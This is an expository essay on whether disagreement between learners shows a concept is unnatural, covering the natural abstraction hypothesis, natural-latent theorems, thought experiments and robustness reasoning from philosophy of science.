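# When different learners form different concepts: is the concept unnatural, or is it missed capacity, elicitation or measurement?

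## Why disagreement between learners is hard to read

People, animals and machine-learning systems all build internal models of the world from what they observe. Researchers in machine learning, neuroscience and philosophy compare these models, partly to find out which concepts belong to the world and which belong only to the system that uses them. When two models differ on a concept, there are usually more mundane explanations than the concept not being part of the world. One learner may have lacked the capacity to form it, or researchers may have failed to elicit it or measure it correctly. They have to rule out these explanations before concluding that the concept belongs only to the system that uses it.

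Suppose two learners see the same scenes, pursue the same goals and are equally free to explore. They are identical except that one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white camera. An experimenter later finds that the first has formed a concept of "blue" and the second has not. The black-and-white camera discarded the relevant information before the second learner could use it, so almost nobody would conclude from the difference that colour is unreal.

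This case is easy to interpret because the experimenter knows about the cameras. Two large neural networks may differ in data, architecture, size and training objective all at once, and the instrument used to compare them may also be faulty.

### Learners, representations, concepts and latent variables

A learner is any system that forms an internal model from observations. Most of the evidence about disagreement comes from trained neural networks, which are programs with many adjustable numbers. A training procedure tunes them until the program does well at a task, such as predicting the next word of a text.

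When a network receives an input, each of its artificial neurons activates to some level. The list of those levels, usually at one layer of the network, is its representation of the input. The list is a vector, so it can be close to or far from other vectors. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) gives the example of a language model in which the vector for "dog" lies fairly close to those for "pet", "bark" and "furry", and farther from the one for "molasses". Comparing vectors from two networks number by number makes no sense, because the twelfth neuron in one has no particular relation to the twelfth neuron in the other. Researchers instead compare how close each representation is to others in the same network. They might ask whether "cat" lies nearer to "dog" than to "jellyfish" in both networks.

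A concept is a distinction or quantity that a learner may represent, such as colour, temperature or "dog". A latent variable is a variable that a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly. In an example from *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Alice models a series of numbers as rolls of a single biased die, so the die's bias is her latent variable. Bob models the same numbers with a big, complicated neural network. They make roughly the same predictions about the next number.

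Alice and Bob disagree about something, but no further roll of the die will reveal it. In *Natural Latents*, the alignment researchers Wentworth and Lorell (2025) connect this to a problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous: two models can make exactly the same testable predictions and have radically different internal structures. An internal difference between two learners therefore does not by itself show that they disagree about the world.

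Finding a latent variable inside a learner does not show that the world contains it. The same problem arises in factor analysis, which explains the correlations among many measurements by a few unobserved factors. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes Brian Everitt's 1984 complaint that investigators name a factor and then write as though the name referred to a thing. "Verbal ability", for example, may only mean that scores on certain tests rise and fall together. Everitt still thought latent variables were useful if they served a scientist's theory.

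### The natural abstraction hypothesis

An abstraction is a summary that drops most of the detail of a system and keeps what is useful for prediction. The natural abstraction hypothesis, which John Wentworth developed, makes three claims about such summaries:

1. The world can be summarised in few variables. A gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but its angle of rotation is enough to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do.
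2. Humans use those summaries. They are the objects and categories of everyday thought and language.
3. Many kinds of learner converge on them, including learners built quite differently from a human brain.

Wentworth calls the three parts abstractability, human-compatibility and convergence. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), a survey and critique of this work, explains why one might expect convergence. A mouse running from a cat doesn't need to know how each hair on the cat moves, because noise soon washes out any effect the hairs have. It does need to know the cat's position and direction, which would be useful for many other purposes too. Learners that need to predict similar things should end up keeping similar information.

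One of the three claims can be true while another is false. The first is mostly about physics and the second is about people, so a disagreement between two neural networks bears directly only on the third. Even for the third claim, the hypothesis allows one learner to lack a concept that another has. One learner might track a gear's speed and another its temperature, and someone who has never seen snow will have no concept of it. On Chan and colleagues' reading, the hypothesis predicts that learners draw on a common stock of abstractions, and that a person who sees snow for the first time will pick up the concept from very few examples.

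AI alignment is the effort to get AI systems to do what people want. *Convergence of abstractions* argues that alignment becomes easier if the environment determines which abstractions a system learns, because designers might then find a representation of human values in the system's world model and use it to set the system's goal. If AI systems do not share human concepts by default, researchers may have to work harder just to get them to use those concepts.

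### Two meanings of "natural"

Work on the hypothesis uses "natural" in two senses, and the May 2026 essay *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* recommends keeping them separate. A concept is natural in the first sense if the structure of the world fixes it regardless of the observer, and in the second if many learners converge on it.

The standard example of the world-fixed sense is a gas in a box. In *The Plan*, Wentworth (2025) explains that each collision multiplies an observer's uncertainty about the molecules' velocities. Soon nothing the observer knew about the starting state is useful for prediction except the quantities that the motion conserves: the total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box. This would be as true for an alien or a superintelligence as for a human physicist. The formal version of the idea uses natural latents, which are latent variables that satisfy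 two conditions on how information is spread over the parts of a system. The explanation is about chaos in the gas and hardly involves minds, and Wentworth calls the approach "territory-first". The "mind-first" approach is to train several networks on real-world data and look inside them for what they have in common.

The two senses need not pick out the same concepts. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* uses a comparison from biology. Sharks and dolphins have very different ancestors but similar bodies, because both had to move fast through water without wasting energy. Squid hunt in the same water but have quite a different shape, because they never had a backbone. This difference does not show that drag has no effect on body shape. Nor does the resemblance between sharks and dolphins show that water alone determines shape, because both animals started out with a spine.

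What a disagreement between learners can show depends on what "natural" means. If it means only that learners converge, then any disagreement counts against naturalness by definition, whatever its cause. But then "blue" is unnatural because a learner with a black-and-white camera can't form the concept, and a bad enough sensor could make any concept unnatural. A defender of this definition can require convergence only among learners with similar sensors, data, resources and goals. Each restriction is sensible, but enough of them together leave only the claim that identical learners learn identical things.

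Now suppose "natural" means fixed by the world. A disagreement then shows that a concept is unnatural only if we assume that both learners would have formed the concept if it were natural, and that the comparison would have found it in both. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) states part of this assumption when it says that networks of different architectures should converge if they discover real patterns. This is reasonable under good conditions, but it fails for the two cameras. Interpreting a real disagreement is mostly a matter of checking whether the assumption holds for the learners being compared.

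Inferring that a concept is natural because learners agree on it also needs an argument. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) collects findings of similar representations in networks with different random starting points, widths, architectures and training objectives. Some researchers think that networks grow more alike as they grow more capable. *An Ontology of Representations* (2026) accepts that current systems converge but disputes the usual interpretation. Because these systems learn from data that people collected, with instruments that people designed, mostly at the scale of human life, they could be converging on the world as humans record it. Adding more datasets would not rule this out, because humans selected those as well.

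Researchers also disagree about whether the similarities or the differences between learners are more informative. Phillip Isola of MIT, a leading proponent of convergence, told Quanta Magazine that studying differences "somehow has less explanatory power than identifying the commonalities". Alexei Efros of Berkeley thinks the differences reveal more, because much of what an image contains is hard to put into words. Efros may well be right, but we can learn about the world from a difference only once we know what caused it.

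### Six explanations of a disagreement

Suppose a comparison finds a concept in one learner and not in another. There are six explanations to consider.

- The concept is not natural, and nothing in the world singles it out. Greek and Chinese astronomers looked at the same stars and grouped them into different constellations.
- The learner's observations do not single the concept out, though the world may. Someone who hears only the total of a restaurant bill cannot work out what the wine cost.
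- The learner lacks capacity, which here covers its data and training as well as its size. A beginner at chess sees the same board as a grandmaster and misses the threat.
- The learner has the concept, but nobody has got the learner to show it; this is a failure of elicitation. A witness who cannot describe a face may still pick it out from a row of photographs.
- The two learners hold the same content in equivalent encodings. One thermometer reads 20 and another reads 68, and the room has a single temperature.
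- The similarity measure, meaning the formula that scores how alike two representations are, has misread them. A plagiarism checker that counts shared phrases will pass a careful paraphrase as original work.

Equivalent encodings and faulty measures are easy to confuse. Equivalent encodings are a property of the learners and exist whether or not anyone compares them. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes independently trained models that have learned the same structure but express it in different coordinates. Its examples include word representations from different languages that a rotation or reflection can align. A faulty measure is a problem with the instrument, which can make learners look more or less alike than they are. According to EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026), Maria Brbic's biomedical machine-learning group re-examined the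 evidence for convergence because of this concern and asked what the similarity scores had meant.

Even an accurate measure of representational similarity may not show whether two learners compute similar functions. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026) analysed two-layer linear networks exactly and simulated nonlinear ones. They found that networks can have similar representations but compute dissimilar functions, and vice versa. Two learners can therefore do the same task equally well and still have a low similarity score.

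It can also be hard to tell an unnatural concept from a different encoding. A commenter on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* pointed out that colours that cluster tightly in RGB (amounts of red, green and blue) often don't in HSL (hue, saturation and lightness). The two systems describe the same colours, and a short formula converts between them, yet a learner that groups nearby points would form different colour categories in each. Another commenter replied that natural abstraction research avoids the problem by working with information, which does not depend on the choice of coordinates. But two learners can have the same information about colour and still group colours differently. Whether they then have the same concept depends on which conversions one is willing to ignore.

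### Several explanations at once

More than one of the six explanations can apply at once. Several do in an experiment from *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026), where the truth about the world is known in advance. The world consists of the map coordinates of 5,075 real cities. Park trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on seven geometric tasks, such as giving the distance between two cities or deciding whether two line segments cross. The networks were given only arbitrary city labels and the correct answers, never coordinates, so any map inside them must have been learned from the tasks.

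Networks trained on different tasks arranged the cities very differently. Training on distances produced thread-like structures, training on angles produced a two-dimensional surface, and training on compass directions produced broken clusters. Positions generated all of the data, so these differences don't show that position on a map is an unnatural concept. A good part of the difference is in how the networks encode position. Park recovered the coordinates from most of the networks with a linear probe, a small model that estimates a quantity as a weighted sum of a network's activations.

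The observations also matter. Rotating or flipping a flat map doesn't change the distances between its points, so a network cannot learn which way is north from distances alone. A probe can still identify north correctly because the experimenter fits it to the true coordinates.

The task about crossing lines needs a different explanation. A network trained on that task alone failed to learn it, and its representations had almost no similarity to those of the other networks. When Park combined the task with any one of the others, the same kind of network learned both. This suggests a failure of training rather than a lack of capacity.

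A low similarity score between networks trained on different tasks is partly an effect of chance. Park measured similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the pattern of similarities among inputs in one network with the pattern in another and gives 1 for a perfect match. The scores varied substantially even between networks that had learned the same task from different random starting points. Training on more tasks reduced this variation and made the networks more similar. Among networks trained on two or three tasks each, pairs with no task in common reached an average CKA of about 0.85 in the later layers. The single-task networks scored well below that, although all except the one for crossing lines had learned their own task to high accuracy.

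## What makes a concept natural, and what that guarantees

Two learners are easiest to compare when they agree about everything they can observe. Alice and Bob, for example, made the same predictions about die rolls using different models. Wentworth and Lorell proved that Alice can be sure Bob's model contains her concept in some form, without looking inside it, if and only if her concept is a natural latent.

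### Mediation and redundancy

Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of the same environment. They agree to divide what they observe into two parts, X₁ and X₂, which could be two regions of space or two periods of time. Each of them explains the observations with a latent variable of their own. Wentworth and Lorell make two assumptions about the models:

- Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every combination of values of X₁ and X₂. They may disagree about other things.
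- Both latent variables satisfy mediation, which means that X₁ and X₂ are independent given the latent variable. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ), where Λ is the latent variable.

The bias of a die mediates between two batches of rolls. The first batch can help someone predict the second, but only if they don't already know the bias.

Alice wants her latent variable to be a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knows the value of his can work out the value of hers. She wants this to hold for any latent variable Bob might choose that satisfies the two assumptions.

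She also needs redundancy, which means that X₁ alone determines her latent variable, and so does X₂ alone. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of cutting a picture of a bike into small patches. The bike's colour is redundant to the extent that any one patch reveals it. A latent variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent.

Either condition is easy to satisfy by itself. A copy of X₁ mediates, because anyone who has the copy can learn nothing more about X₁ from X₂. A constant is redundant, because it takes no information to work out. It is much harder to find a single variable that explains the whole connection between the two parts and can also be worked out from either part alone.

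### Why natural latents translate

The main theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. Suppose M is a mediator, so X₁ and X₂ are independent once we fix the value of M. Suppose also that R is redundant, so it is a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂. Then, for any fixed value of M, R is independent of itself, so it must be constant. R therefore has a single value for each value of M.

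If Alice's latent variable is natural, it is redundant. Bob's mediates by assumption, so Bob's determines Alice's and she has her guarantee.

Only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob could use a copy of X₁ as his latent variable, since a copy of X₁ mediates, or a copy of X₂ for the same reason. If Alice's latent variable is a function of whatever Bob might choose, it must be a function of X₁ and also of X₂, which is what redundancy means. Hers already mediates by assumption, so it is natural. The guarantee also means that two natural latents over the same X₁ and X₂ determine each other and differ only in how their values are labeled.

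Two examples from *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (Karakasis and Saad, 2026) help illustrate the conditions. Let S, U and V be three independent flips of a fair coin, each recorded as 0 or 1. Suppose X₁ consists of S and U, and X₂ consists of S and V. Then S is a natural latent, because it appears in both parts and is the only thing that connects them. Now suppose instead that X₁ is 1 if S and U are both 1 and 0 otherwise, and that X₂ is 1 if S and V are both 1 and 0 otherwise. S still mediates between X₁ and X₂. But someone who sees that X₁ is 0 can't tell whether S, U or both were 0, and no variable except a constant can be determined from each part alone.

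S is the real common cause in both cases, but it is a natural latent only in the first. So a latent variable can correspond to something real without any guarantee that other learners will have it.

Exact natural latents are uncommon outside toy examples like this one, so Wentworth and Lorell also proved approximate versions of the theorems. They measure the errors in redundancy and mediation in bits. The redundancy error is the uncertainty that remains about the latent variable after someone has seen only one part. Once Bob's latent variable is known, the remaining uncertainty about Alice's is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. The theorems still assume that Alice and Bob make identical predictions, whereas two trained networks usually agree only approximately, a case that needs separate treatment.

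### Temperature and coin flips

The temperature of the gas in a box is an approximate natural latent. If the gas is in equilibrium and is divided into chunks that each contain a great many molecules, anyone can precisely estimate the temperature from any one chunk, so temperature is approximately redundant. Chaotic collisions have wiped out any connection other than temperature between the molecules in well-separated chunks, so temperature approximately mediates between those chunks. A learner that tracked every molecule in one chunk would not need a variable for temperature, but anyone with access to its model could compute the temperature from that model.

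Wentworth and Lorell work through a second example numerically. A coin has an unknown bias, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely beforehand. Someone flips it 1,000 times and notes the median result, which is whichever side came up more often, then flips it another 1,000 times. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The median is approximately redundant, since the two batches will nearly always have the same median unless the coin is close to fair.

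They calculated that seeing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first. The mediation error is zero, so by the theorem the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. The median has two equally likely values and so carries one bit, most of which the bias determines. A rough check gives a figure close to 0.058. A batch of 1,000 flips measures the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is seriously in doubt only for coins within 0.03 of fair. Those coins make up about 6% of the possibilities and each contributes roughly one bit, which averages to about 0.06 bits.

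The median is not itself a natural latent, because it doesn't mediate between batches. A batch with 900 heads and a batch with 510 heads have the same median but lead to very different expectations about the next batch. Wentworth and Lorell do expect the bias of a die to be an approximately natural latent between the first 500 rolls and the next 500. The batches need to be large because a single roll gives very little information about the bias.

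### When no natural latent exists

Suppose X₁ and X₂ are a Gaussian pair (each follows a bell curve) with a correlation of 0.5, roughly that between the heights of parents and their adult children. If some non-constant function of X₁ always equalled some function of X₂, the two functions would have a correlation of 1. Karakasis and Saad report that for a Gaussian pair, no choice of functions gives a higher correlation than the original variables have, which here is 0.5. The only redundant variables are therefore constants. A constant can't mediate between correlated variables, so no exact natural latent exists.

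There are still plenty of mediators. One of them is a hidden factor W that contributes equally to both observations:

X₁ = √0.5 × W + √0.5 × N₁
X₂ = √0.5 × W + √0.5 × N₂

W, N₁ and N₂ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. A copy of X₁ is also a mediator, and so is a copy of X₂. There is a continuous range of mediators between these two. For any a from 0.5 to 1, a hidden factor can have weight a in X₁ and weight 0.5/a in X₂, with independent noise making up the rest.

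If Alice uses X₁ as her latent variable and Bob uses X₂, they make identical predictions, but the best possible estimate of Alice's latent variable from Bob's accounts for only a quarter of its variance. Neither has made a mistake, and more data of the same kind would not make their latent variables agree. Their sensors and capacity are the same, so they disagree only because the concept is unnatural.

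Information theorists studied the two conditions separately long before anyone combined them into natural latents. In 1973 Gács and Körner asked how much information two variables share if that information must be computable from each one alone. In 1975 Wyner asked how little information a mediator between them can carry. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. Karakasis and Saad explain that Gács and Körner's quantity is never larger than the mutual information and Wyner's is never smaller. All three are equal only when something computable from each variable explains their whole dependence, which means that an exact natural latent exists.

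For a Gaussian pair with a correlation of 0.5, Gács and Körner's quantity is zero. The formulas in Sula and Gastpar (2019), *On Wyner's Common Information in the Gaussian Case*, give a mutual information of about 0.21 bits and a smallest mediator of about 0.79 bits. Any latent variable that explains the connection must therefore carry at least 0.58 bits about the observations beyond what they share, and different learners can use different details for those bits.

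More observations can make W approximately natural. Suppose 2,000 measurements all depend on W in the same way, and we divide them into two groups of 1,000. The average of either group gives W to within about 0.03. So a variable can be far from natural over one pair of measurements but close to natural over two large groups. Whether a concept is natural depends partly on how we divide the observations, and the theorems assume that the learners have already agreed on a division.

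### What the theorems exclude and what they leave open

Each assumption excludes some of the explanations for a disagreement. Alice and Bob must have the same observables, so the theorems don't apply to the learners with different cameras, because the one with the black-and-white camera has no probabilities for colours. Alice and Bob must also make the same predictions. A learner without the capacity or the data to model how X₁ and X₂ are related would not meet this assumption.

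The assumption of equal predictions also excludes some differences in objective. Most image classifiers learn to predict an image's label and don't model the image itself. The theorems therefore don't cover two classifiers that give every image the same label but model the relation between its left and right halves differently, or not at all.

The theorem assumes that Bob's latent variable mediates between X₁ and X₂, meaning that it accounts for everything that connects them. In a neural network, that information may be spread over many layers, so the one layer an experimenter examines may not mediate. If it doesn't, failing to find Alice's concept there wouldn't contradict the theorem.

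The conclusion that Alice's latent variable is a function of Bob's means only that the value of his determines the value of hers. Suppose Bob's model stores the temperature of a gas in encrypted form. The temperature is still a function of what the model stores, but computing it without the key could be infeasible. Two similar temperatures might have completely different codes, so a linear probe would fail and a measure based on distances would show no resemblance to Alice's model. Bob might also be unable to report the temperature when asked. Even when both learners satisfy every assumption, a natural concept can appear to be missing because of its encoding, poor elicitation or a faulty measure.

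The theorems also do not show that learners share only natural concepts. For example, two copies of the same network, trained the same way, may well learn the same mediator for the Gaussian pair. Identifiability theory studies which latent variables the observations can determine under further assumptions about the learners.

Wentworth and Lorell give plausible reasons to expect learners to use natural latents, but they present these as intuitions and don't prove that learners will. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, which suits a learner that has to pass predictions through a narrow channel. It is also the largest redundant variable, so it helps a learner cope when some of its inputs are missing or wrong. Most of the controversy about natural abstractions is about whether learners will use natural latents.

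### The pixel game

The essay *Abstractions are not Natural*, the source of the two-camera example, argues that learners share concepts almost entirely because the learners are alike. Its main example is a game on a 6-by-6 grid of black or white pixels. An agent sees the whole grid and, at each step, can either move a cursor one square or flip the colour of the pixel under it. After a million steps, the agent scores one point for each black pixel in the top half and each white pixel in the bottom half. The grid then resets to a random pattern.

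A lookup table that lists what to do at each of the 36 positions plays perfectly. A shorter program splits the grid into top and bottom halves and needs only one rule for each. Training that penalised long programs would tend to find the shorter one, while training without the penalty might produce the table. The two agents would play equally well, but only the one with the shorter program would have the concept "top half".

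The essay then describes two agents that have the same senses and the same pressure towards short programs, and differ only in their objective. The first is scored as before, while the second earns points for white pixels around the outer rim and black pixels in the central 4-by-4 square. According to the essay, the first should form the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and the second "rim" and "middle". Neither division gives any information about the other, because the middle takes up the same share of the top half as of the bottom half.

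This is a thought experiment, and the essay doesn't report training any agents. Its prediction is still very plausible, and the example doesn't conflict with the theorems. If the reset sets each pixel independently at random, no part of the grid carries information about any other part, so the only natural latents are constants. All four concepts come from the scoring rules. The example shows that learners can need concepts that are not natural latents of their environment, and that their goals can determine which concepts they form.

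A commenter on the essay responded by putting both agents on the same grid. Each agent then has to predict what the other will do to the pixels, so the other's goal becomes part of its environment, and the first agent has a reason to learn "rim" and "middle". The reply works, but it makes a concept's naturalness depend on which other agents are present, unlike the naturalness of temperature in a gas.

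### Wentworth's reply

Wentworth replied in the comments that we should expect convergence only if learners interact with mostly the same environment. They don't need similar senses, although learners with very different senses may need to be more capable before they converge. Humans can't see infrared, microwaves or radio waves, but all of these became useful concepts as human abilities grew. Learners don't need similar goals either, provided that their goals reward fairly general abilities and they acquire those abilities.

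On this view, each environment has a discrete set of natural abstractions. A fully general agent has to be able to use nearly all of them, learning some as needed. A narrower or weaker agent uses a subset, and weak agents with similar senses or goals tend to use similar subsets. Wentworth doesn't expect agents to be spread along a continuum of abstractions.

Wentworth claims that an agent needs natural abstractions to reason correctly with little computation. An agent could do without them, for example by simulating everything at the quantum level, but that might take exponentially more computation. It could also use an abstraction that takes little computation but doesn't match the world, and it would then make mistakes.

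This reply works fairly well for the lookup table, which is a correct way to play without the abstraction. The table is short for a grid of 36 pixels, but it grows with every pixel added, while the rule about halves stays the same length. The reply works less well for the two objectives. Wentworth can correctly say that neither agent is general enough to count, but if we judge an agent's generality by whether it has the expected concepts, no agent could ever count against the hypothesis. Generality needs an independent test, such as success on a wide range of tasks chosen in advance.

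The prediction that concepts form a discrete set is more informative, and the theorems partly support it. All exact natural latents over the same two parts are equivalent, so they don't form a continuum. But the Gaussian pair has no natural latent and a continuum of mediators. How discrete real learners' concepts are will depend on how often the world resembles the gas and how often it resembles the Gaussian pair, which is an empirical question.

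### Convergence that depends on the learner

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* takes a position between these two, accepting that learners often converge but attributing this to shared pressures as well as a shared world. Some of these pressures are nearly universal. Computation always uses energy, so every learner benefits from compressing what it knows. Treating an apple as an object, for example, often replaces roughly 10²⁵ physical quantities with a handful. On this view, we should expect aliens to have arithmetic, geometry and approximate objects. We should also expect them to share categories such as "container" and "liquid" if they lived at a similar scale to ours, and "chair" or "money" if they studied Earth.

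Other concepts may depend on architecture. The essay's main example is image classifiers, whose concepts mostly match human ones on ordinary photographs but can differ on images altered to fool them. An attacker can make a standard classifier label an apple as a toaster by changing the image so slightly that a person barely notices.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, tried to close this gap by imitating the way eyes take in a scene. They gave a classifier several copies of each image at once, at resolutions from 32 pixels a side down to 4, with added noise and small shifts in position and colour. They also combined predictions from the network's intermediate layers, because they had found that these often still match the original object when an attack changes the final output. They reported that the classifier correctly classified about 72% of images under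 attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, and about 48% on the harder CIFAR-100. The changes that fooled it often made sense to people. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* describes an attack that turned a cloud into a mountain by adding a dark outline and using the white of the cloud as snow. The essay concludes that human-like visual concepts are convergent for learners trained on internet images, but only if the architecture makes the learners handle many scales consistently.

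Later tests weaken this example. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the classifier from the released code and attacked it more carefully. Accuracy under attack fell from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. The classifier's randomness and its way of combining predictions had hidden its weaknesses from the standard attack. People could easily interpret some of the changes that fooled it, but not others. The inadequate test had made the classifier's concepts look more human than they were, so the original study is not good evidence that handling several scales is enough to produce human concepts. Even so, architecture probably affects which concepts a network learns.

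A commenter on the essay objected more generally that the pressures that matter are to predict well and to use time and memory efficiently, and that nearly every learner is under both. If learners converge only when they share many more pressures than these, the commenter argued, the hypothesis loses the strength that made it interesting. The essay would presumably reply that this may well be the case. It accepts natural latents as one important source of convergence, but says they don't determine which concepts a given learner will use or how well those concepts survive a change of architecture or objective.

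The essay's main concern is moral concepts. A language model's concept of goodness might match the human one in nearly every ordinary case but differ from it when a powerful system optimises for the model's concept, as a model's concept of an apple differs from ours under adversarial attack. Such a divergence should be less of a danger if goodness is natural in the stronger sense.

### What would count against each view

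Wentworth says the clearest evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis would be capable, general-purpose learners in the same environment failing to converge on the same concepts when their goals or training pressures differ. It would also count against the hypothesis if such learners used a continuum of concepts. A failure to converge among narrow learners would not count against it, so much of the evidence from small networks trained on a single task cannot be used against it.

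*Abstractions are not Natural* calls for an example of a concept that survives changes in a learner's senses, selection pressures and goals. It also includes an offer to design, for any given concept, a learner that lacks it. Such a learner would not settle much, since Wentworth already accepts that a learner can avoid a natural abstraction at some disadvantage. A learner that lacked the concept and still performed well across many tasks, without any added disadvantage, would be much stronger evidence for the essay. A concept that kept appearing in learners with very different designs and goals would be evidence against it.

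The essay also reports a suggestion that would replace the all-or-nothing question with one of degree. Small changes to a learner's goal might alter its concepts only slightly, so a large difference in concepts would require a very large difference in goals. Testing this would require measures of distance between goals and between sets of concepts, and the essay's author knew of no work that had developed them.

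Agreement between similar learners can't distinguish the natural hypothesis from the convergent one, because both predict it. If similar learners under similar pressures regularly formed different concepts, that would be evidence against both. It is more informative to change the architecture, the objective or the amount of optimisation a great deal. If a concept survived all of these changes, contingency could explain little about it. If a concept disappeared when only the architecture changed, with no loss of general ability, that would favour the convergent hypothesis. Researchers can also test for mediation and redundancy directly in the data, which doesn't require learners to agree.

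## How far disagreement can count against a concept

Wentworth accepts that a concept looks less natural if capable learners fail to converge on it. Their disagreement is weaker evidence if they could easily have disagreed even about a natural concept. Philosophers of science have studied a similar problem for decades, but they usually ask why agreement between several methods makes a result more credible.

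### When methods agree

In 1966 the population biologist Richard Levins pointed out that every mathematical model of an ecosystem contains false simplifications, so a result may come from the simplifications rather than the biology. He proposed treating the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. A result that follows from all of them probably doesn't depend on any one simplification.

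Lehtinen's *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* discusses a pesticide that affects predators and their prey in the same proportion. A simple model predicts, surprisingly, that the prey will become more common and the predators rarer. Modellers later got the same result without assuming that the prey cannot take cover.

In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, Wimsatt (1981) extended the idea to measurement, experiment and perception, and called it robustness analysis. Researchers study something in several independent ways, look for what stays the same, work out the conditions under which it does, and explain the cases where it doesn't.

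Using several methods helps because they are less likely to all mislead us at once. If each of m methods misleads us with probability p, and they fail independently, they all mislead us with probability pᵐ. For three methods with p = 0.2, that is 0.008. A chain of reasoning, by contrast, becomes less reliable as it gets longer. If a conclusion needs m steps and each independently goes wrong with probability p, all of them are sound with probability (1 − p)ᵐ, which is only 0.33 for five steps with p = 0.2.

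Both calculations apply to learners. Networks with different architectures are a bit like different methods of detecting concepts, so each additional network that forms a concept makes the concept less likely to be an accident of one design. Concluding that a concept is unnatural because two learners differ on it is more like a chain, since it is safe only if every step of the comparison worked.

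### When methods disagree

Stegenga (2009), in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance*, objects that robustness gives scientists little help when they most need it, because in hard cases different methods usually give conflicting results. Stegenga's example is influenza. Clinicians tended to believe it spread only by contact and large droplets, since outbreaks rarely jumped long distances and hospital staff seldom caught it without close contact with a patient. Some virologists thought it could also travel through the air, citing animal experiments, mathematical models and a passenger who had infected many others on a grounded aircraft.

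Health authorities had to decide whether hospital staff needed expensive fitted masks or cheap surgical ones. The UK Department of Health appealed to the "balance of evidence", but nobody had a principled way to work out that balance.

Stegenga distinguishes inconsistent evidence, where one method supports a claim and another supports its denial, from incongruous evidence, where the methods produce such different kinds of result that comparing them takes further assumptions. Comparisons of learners can run into both problems. Two probes might give opposite results on whether a network represents a concept. Or a probe might recover the concept with 90% accuracy from a network that fails a behavioural test and has a similarity score of 0.4 with another network. There is no agreed way to combine these three results into one verdict.

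Hey (2015), in *Robust and Discordant Evidence*, replies that robustness is still important as an aim of inquiry. If agreement is a goal, disagreement is useful because it shows that some assumption needs attention.

Wimsatt describes how researchers can look for the faulty assumption. If two instruments observe the same object, any difference between their readings must come from how they interact with it. For example, space scientists combined many pictures of Mars so that random noise would average out. This also removed the moon Deimos, which was in a different place in each picture. The scientists knew Deimos was there, so they could correct the procedure until it appeared. Researchers don't know in advance whether a disputed concept is present, so they need to test their methods on concepts they already know are present.

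Collecting more data doesn't always help. Reijula and Blanco Sequeiros (2024), in *Persistent Evidential Discordance*, distinguish one-off mistakes and random noise from bias, which pushes results in the same direction every time. They recommend comparing, step by step, how each side got from raw data to its conclusion. Training fifty more pairs of networks would show whether a disagreement came from unlucky random starting points, but it would not help if the similarity measure was unsuitable for all fifty.

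### What independence requires

The argument from agreement assumes that methods fail independently. Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, argue that researchers often misjudge whether methods are independent. In the 1950s and 1960s, cell biologists reported a structure in bacteria, the mesosome, which they had seen with both light and electron microscopes. Most biologists now think it was an artefact. The methods had seemed independent, but they relied on the same technique for preparing samples.

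Even clues with nothing obvious in common can mislead. Stegenga and Menon imagine a detective who finds a blond hair and some type A blood, both from the murderer. Half the suspects are from La Jolla. Of these, 60% are blond and 60% have type A blood, compared with 40% and 40% of the other suspects. Either clue alone raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla to 60%. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects are both blond and type A, compared with 40% of the others, so the two clues together lower the probability from 50% to 33%.

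To exclude such cases, Stegenga and Menon require the pieces of evidence to be independent given the hypothesis. For a hypothesis H and two pieces of evidence E₁ and E₂,

P(E₁, E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | H),

and the same must hold given that H is false. This has the same form as mediation, with the hypothesis in place of the latent variable. If it holds and each piece of evidence supports H, both together support H more than either does alone.

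Researchers often can't tell whether the condition holds. Two networks with different architectures may have learned from the same photographs, and a quirk of those photographs could give both the same unnatural concept.

### Tests that rule out a rival explanation

Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, argues that independence is the wrong requirement. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains moving in water. He tried pollen from other plants, then inorganic powders, and saw the same motion. These experiments were far from independent, since a fault in one could easily have affected the next.

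The later experiments were still worth doing, because each ruled out an explanation that the earlier ones had left open. Testing other pollens ruled out the unusual shape of the first grains as the cause of the motion, and testing powdered rock ruled out a vital force in living matter. Einstein later explained the motion by the movement of molecules in the water. On Schupbach's account, a new test adds support to a hypothesis if the hypothesis leads us to expect the same result again and a rival that hasn't been ruled out leads us to expect a different one.

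The same reasoning can support the claim that a concept is unnatural. Suppose a small network lacks a concept that a differently designed network has. Repeating the comparison with ten more small networks would add little. Training a much larger version of the small network would be better, because the disagreement should disappear if capacity was the problem and persist if the concept is unnatural.

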